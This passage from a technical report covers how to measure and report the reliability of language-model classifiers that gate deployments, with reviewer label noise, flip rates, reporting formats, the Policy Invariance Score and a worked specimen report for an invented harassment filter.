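The weight λ depends on how well the classifier tracks the human labels. A poor classifier gets a small weight, so it adds little precision but does less harm to the estimate. If λ is 0.5, reviewers find violations in 3% of the sample, and the classifier flags 5.5% of the sample and 5% of the full test set, the estimate is 3% + 0.5 × (5% − 5.5%) = 2.75%. The method requires a new set of human labels for every system.

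### When the gold labels are unreliable

Both methods correct the rate towards whatever the reviewers would have said, and reviewers make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items violate the policy and reviewers label 1% of items wrongly, whether they violate or not. The gold labels will contain about 20 correct "violates" labels and 10 incorrect ones. A perfect classifier would then seem to have a sensitivity of 67%. A classifier that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers will look better than it is. Pinterest reduces this problem by checking its classifier against the majority of three human labels.

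Adding reviewers doesn't help if an item has two defensible verdicts. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between lapses of attention, real differences in interpretation, and the effect of making reviewers choose one answer when they find two reasonable. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one answer is reasonable.

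Suppose 30% of reviewers think a comment clearly violates the policy, 30% think it clearly doesn't, and 40% find either verdict reasonable. If reviewers have to choose, "violates" could get anywhere from 30% to 70% of the votes, depending on how the last group chooses. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal the underlying opinions, even if no reviewer makes a mistake. Letting reviewers select both answers, or adding a "maybe" option, preserves the information about who finds either verdict reasonable.

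In one simulation, allow-or-suppress decisions based on a single rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. The simulated items evenly covered every possible split of opinion among raters, so the figure is probably lower in real moderation, where most items are clear. One rating with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced-choice ratings.

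The same study shows how much an evaluation can depend on the treatment of ambiguous items. It used online comments for which the available labels combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often two judges agreed with the human raters under two such assumptions.

| Share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
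|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 6% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |

The study's main finding, that common validation methods can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the best one, comes from the second row. Mistral Small most likely improved because it called nearly every comment toxic, and the second assumption makes most comments count as toxic. A classifier that gives almost every comment the same label can therefore look useless or excellent depending on the assumption, and the available labels don't show which assumption is right.

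### Uncertain verdicts at a gate

If reviewers split evenly over a comment, a classifier that flags it half the time arguably reflects their disagreement accurately. A stable verdict would suggest a certainty that neither the policy nor the reviewers support. This is a fair argument against treating every flip as an error, and against rewarding a developer for lowering the temperature until the flips disappear.

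Weng and colleagues' results on clear and ambiguous records showed that a classifier's instability may have little to do with human disagreement. Before treating flipped verdicts as a sign of ambiguity, an operator would have to show that they occur mainly on items that reviewers disagree on.

A gate also has to treat like cases alike. If two people post the same comment and the gate blocks only one, the policy's ambiguity doesn't justify the difference. Gomez and colleagues argue that conflicting predictions from equally good models make it hard to enforce a consistent policy and can harm freedom of expression. Random verdicts also let people get a message through by resubmitting it, since a message with a 50% chance of passing each time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

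The two views conflict less if the operator separates estimating uncertainty from acting on it. The operator can use repeated calls or different models to identify uncertain items, then apply a fixed rule to all of them, such as allowing them, blocking them or sending them to a reviewer. The rule belongs in the policy because it can matter more than the classifier's errors. If 1,000 test responses include 15 clear violations and 40 that reviewers could defensibly judge either way, the violation rate is 1.5% or 5.5%, depending on whether the rule counts those 40 as violations. More calls to the classifier won't settle which figure to compare with the release limit.

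A fixed rule based on a misreading of the policy blocks everyone who writes in a certain way every time, whereas random verdicts would let some of them through. But users can recognise and appeal a consistent mistake more easily, and the operator can correct it for everyone by changing one rule.

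## What to report before a classifier gates a deployment

A reviewer deciding whether to trust a gate needs to know which configuration produced the verdicts, how often they change and how often they are wrong. Several groups have proposed standard formats for reporting this, but each format omits something a gate depends on.

### Proposed reporting formats

The oldest proposal comes from medicine, where Kottner, Audigé and colleagues proposed 15 reporting items in 2011 for studies of human raters. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) sets out these items. Researchers who follow it describe the population of raters, the time between repeated ratings, and whether the ratings were independent. They also report reliability and agreement, each with a measure of uncertainty. Most of this also applies to language models. To show independence, for example,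 an operator could confirm that no cache returned a stored verdict. The checklist has no item for accuracy, because it covers only reliability and agreement.

The Judge Card, from Weng and colleagues, is the most specific about settings. It records the model version, the audit date, the temperature, the output format and the rule for retrying unreadable replies. It also has fields for jitter, for excess flips under each type of rewrite, and for the response to a stricter or more lenient policy. Weng and colleagues intend the card to accompany accuracy figures, but it has no field for them.

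Zhu proposes four reporting lines:

1. The size of the test set and how much its gold scores vary.
2. Each reliability coefficient beside its value on the gold labels.
3. A label that identifies Φ(λ) as a dependability coefficient, so that nobody compares it with an accuracy.
4. How often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, overall and for each line of the checklist.

The fourth line, the breakdown of errors, is the most useful for a classifier that gates a deployment. In Zhu's own test, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the breakdown shows which checklist lines to rewrite. An operator could report errors by policy clause in the same way. Zhu also recommends a study of reworded instructions, but none of the four lines includes its result.

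The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, from Norman and colleagues, has five steps. A team reports kappa or alpha alongside exact match, tests both orders of each pair of answers, repeats every judgment at least three times at temperature 0, and uses at least two benchmarks. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, the team also checks that position bias is below 0.10. The order test and position-bias check don't apply to a classifier that reads one item at a time. An operator should also repeat calls at the temperature the gate will use, which may not be 0.

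Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) take a much broader approach in *LLJ Cards* ("LLJ" is short for a language model used as a judge). Their 45 questions cover who will use the results, whose values the criteria reflect, and what harm a wrong result could cause. The only question about reliability is whether the team tested for it, and the choice of statistic is left to the team. Another question is which models and prompts the team tried, which makes it harder to report only the most favourable configuration.

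| Format | Repeated calls | Reworded policy | Errors in each direction | Intervals | Full configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRRAS | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Judge Card | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four reporting lines | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum Viable Validation Protocol | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| LLJ Cards | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | Yes |

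NIST AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, is a guide to analysing benchmark scores rather than a reporting format. NIST's overview of it, *New Report*, advises evaluators to distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which applies to the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which applies to all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators should likewise specify whether a violation rate means "3.5% of these 1,000 responses" or the broader claim "3.5% of responses like these".

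### The Policy Invariance Score

The summary field of the Judge Card combines three results into a Policy Invariance Score (PIS):

$$\text{PIS} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 5\,[\,0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1 - R) + 0.3\,U\,]\right)$$

Δ is the excess flip rate over all certified rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. R is the share of flips that go from "unsafe" to "safe" when a lenient policy replaces a strict one. U is the share of all flips under rewrites that are unreasonable, meaning that they occur on clear records under certified rewrites. Weng and colleagues call a judge "robust" if it scores at least 0.8, "moderate" from 0.6, "fragile" from 0.4 and "unreliable" below 0.4.

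For DeepSeek-V3.2, Δ is 0.035, R is 1 and U is 0.43, so the score is 1 − 5 × (0.014 + 0 + 0.129), or about 0.28. The table shows how many points each judge loses on each input.

| Judge | Lost to excess flips | Lost to flips in the wrong direction | Lost to unreasonable flips | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
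| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

(Gemini's score falls to 0.03 if unreadable replies count as flips.)

Excess flips have the largest weight in the score but little influence on it, because they amount to only a few percent of verdicts, while the share of unreasonable flips ranges from 18% to 43%. Under the second policy that Weng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.64 with an excess flip rate of 6.1%, while Claude Haiku scored lower, at 0.57, even though its rate was only 0.5%.

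The dominant input, U, is also the weakest of the three, since it includes jitter and depends on how many clear records are in the sample. A judge with no excess flips and perfect direction, whose remaining flips fall at random, would score 0.55 if half the records were clear and 0.40 if two thirds were. U is also a share of flips, so it doesn't reflect how many flips there are. A judge that flipped only twice in 1,000 comparisons, both times on clear records under certified rewrites, would have a U of 1 and a score of 0.

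R has a similar gap. A judge that changed only one verdict out of 200 when the policy became more lenient would get a perfect R if that change was in the right direction. The card's separate field for the strict-to-lenient flip rate would reveal the problem.

Weng and colleagues say that they based the weights on their prior view of how serious each failure is, and that nobody has validated them against later outcomes. They tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4 mini came first in nearly all of them. The choice of policy made more difference. Under the second policy, DeepSeek's score rose to 0.66, the highest of the judges with a single score. The researchers suggest fitting the weights to outcomes such as errors confirmed by experts or the consequences of wrong decisions, and expect different uses to need different weights.

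The scaling constant of 5 has even less justification. Weng and colleagues chose it so that the worst result they observed would score near zero. The constant determines the judges' labels, though not their order. With a constant of 2, GPT-5.6-sol would score 0.81 and count as robust instead of fragile. An operator is better off using the separate results, which the card also includes.

### What OpenAI publishes about gpt-oss-safeguard

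Developers could supply many of these figures. For classification, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard gives accuracy on an internal test with several policies in the prompt and F1 on two public datasets. It has no results for repeated calls, reworded policies or agreement between models, and no separate rates for missed violations and false alarms. It also omits the temperature and reasoning effort used in the classification tests.

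An operator needs to know a classifier's accuracy on each policy, which is hard to work out from OpenAI's published figures. The larger model scored 46.3% on the internal test, where an answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold labels for every policy at once. If errors were independent, that score would mean about 93% accuracy per policy with ten policies, or about 86% with five, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.

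The F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset also doesn't show how many violations a gate would miss or how many of its flags would be wrong. A classifier would get that score if it caught 95% of violations and was right about 73.5% of its flags, or if it caught only 73.5% of violations and was right about 95% of its flags.

The report also gives no consistency or accuracy figures for the language-model graders used in its chatbot safety tests. It covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show what other developers disclose.

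### A specimen report for an invented classifier

Suppose the operator of a chat service wants to block harassing messages before anyone receives them. The operator takes 2,000 random messages from a week of traffic and adds 260 violations that users had reported. Two models each judge every random message twice under each of three equivalent wordings of the policy, which takes 24,000 calls. Three reviewers label every message.

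The *false-allow rate* is the share of violating messages that the classifier lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable messages that it blocks. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Line | Result | Needs gold labels | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model A, version of 3 November 2026; policy version 12; template version 4; temperature 0; low reasoning effort; one retry, then human review | No | Both |
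| Prevalence | 40 of 2,000 random messages, 2.0% (1.4% to 2.7%) | Yes | Both |
| Jitter | 8 of 2,000 verdicts, 0.4% (0.2% to 0.8%) | No | Item |
| Excess flips, two certified rewrites | 0.6 points (0.1 to 1.1); 20 flips in each direction | No | Both |
| Response to an edited rule | 44 of 50 verdicts that should change did; 49 of 50 others stayed the same | Yes | Both |
| Agreement with model B | Both flag 40, only A flags 15, only B flags 25; kappa 0.66 (0.55 to 0.76) | No | System |
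| Variance components | Items 58%, models 25%, wordings 10%, reruns 7% | No | System |
| False-allow rate | 36 of 300 violations, 12% (9% to 16%) | Yes | Both |
| False-block rate | 20 of 1,960 acceptable messages, 1.0% (0.6% to 1.6%) | Yes | Both |
| Messages that flip | 31 under model A, of which 17 quote someone else's insult | No | Item |

The last column shows where each line matters most. Random flips largely cancel out in a violation rate, but differences between models don't. An operator who runs an item gate on a fixed version of model A could leave out model B.

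Model A's false-block rate was only 1.0%, but more than a third of the random messages it flagged (20 of 55) were acceptable.

The true false-allow rate may be higher than measured, because most of the 300 violations came from user reports, and subtle harassment that nobody reported could be harder to catch.

The list of flipped messages may be the most useful line. It suggests that the policy doesn't make clear whether quoting an insult counts as harassment, and adding one sentence to the policy might settle 17 of the 31 cases. The operator should share the messages themselves only with auditors, since anyone trying to evade the filter could copy them.

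### Acceptance limits based on the cost of errors

The kappa of 0.66 in the specimen falls just short of the conventional 0.67, but that is a poor reason to reject the classifier. A better test is the expected cost of its errors. If r is the prevalence, the cost per message is

$$r \times \text{false-allow rate} \times C_{\text{allow}} + (1-r) \times \text{false-block rate} \times C_{\text{block}}$$

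where C_allow is the cost of letting a violation through and C_block the cost of blocking an acceptable message.

In 10,000 messages, the specimen classifier would let through about 24 violations and block about 100 acceptable messages. Suppose a stricter configuration would let through 12 and block 200. The stricter one is better only if a missed violation does more than about eight times as much harm as a wrongful block (100 extra blocks divided by 12 fewer misses). That is plausible for threats of violence but doubtful for mild rudeness, so the same classifier could be acceptable for one policy and not for another.

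Limits on flips should also depend on the consequences of those flips. Before their experiment, Weng and colleagues decided that excess flips would matter in practice at five percentage points. In the specimen, five points would be 100 verdicts, almost twice the number of messages the classifier flags. When violations are rare, it makes more sense to set the limit as a share of flagged messages. If four of the eight jitter flips went from "violates" to "does not violate", about 7% of blocked users could get through by resending the same message. The operator can decide whether that is tolerable.

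Chehbouni and colleagues agree that what counts as good enough depends on the task, and add that even moderate agreement may be acceptable if it matches the state of the art or suits the intended use. Suitability is the stronger reason, because even the best available classifier may block too many acceptable messages. In that case, the operator can use it to sort messages for human review instead.

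### When to measure again

Every measurement needs repeating when the model version changes, but providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues note. When Weng and colleagues collected fresh verdicts under the same policy, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48, which moved it from "unreliable" to "fragile". One precaution is to send a fixed set of messages through the gate every week and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. A flip rate well above the recorded jitter suggests something has changed.

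After a policy edit, reviewers need to relabel the messages that the edited clause could affect. The operator should then rerun the classifier on all the messages, because an edit to one clause can change how the model applies the others. The operator should also repeat the rewording test.

A change in traffic can make a gate worse even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If prevalence in the specimen fell from 2% to 0.5%, the share of blocked messages that were acceptable would rise from 36% to about 70%. A sudden change in the number of flags is a useful warning, but the operator needs a new labelled sample to tell whether prevalence or the error rates have changed.

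Changing the template, temperature or threshold also creates a new configuration. A new threshold is the easiest change to check, because the operator can apply it to stored scores without running the classifier again.

### The cost of a full report

The specimen takes 24,460 calls: 24,000 for the crossed design, 260 for the reported violations and 200 for testing 100 messages before and after a rule edit. At the price Messing paid for safety verdicts, these would cost roughly $6, which even a small team that changes its policy every month could afford. Reasoning models that read long records of agents' actions cost far more. At five cents a call, the total would be about $1,200.

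Human labels are the larger expense. Three reviewers reading 2,360 messages make about 7,100 judgments, which takes 59 hours at 30 seconds each.

The operator can save most of that time by having reviewers read only the 55 messages that model A flagged. Wrongful blocks occur only among flagged messages, so reviewers would still find all 20, and skipping the other 1,945 messages would cut the work to about 10 hours. But they would also skip five violations that the classifier missed. The operator would then have to estimate the false-allow rate entirely from violations that users had reported, and could estimate prevalence only indirectly. A compromise is to read all the flagged messages and a random sample of the rest.

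The objection is stronger for long policies. Weng and colleagues point out that certifying rewrites takes more work as a policy gets longer, and that their results may not apply to policies with hundreds of clauses. An operator with such a policy could start by rewording only the clauses that trigger most of the flags, and record which clauses remain untested.
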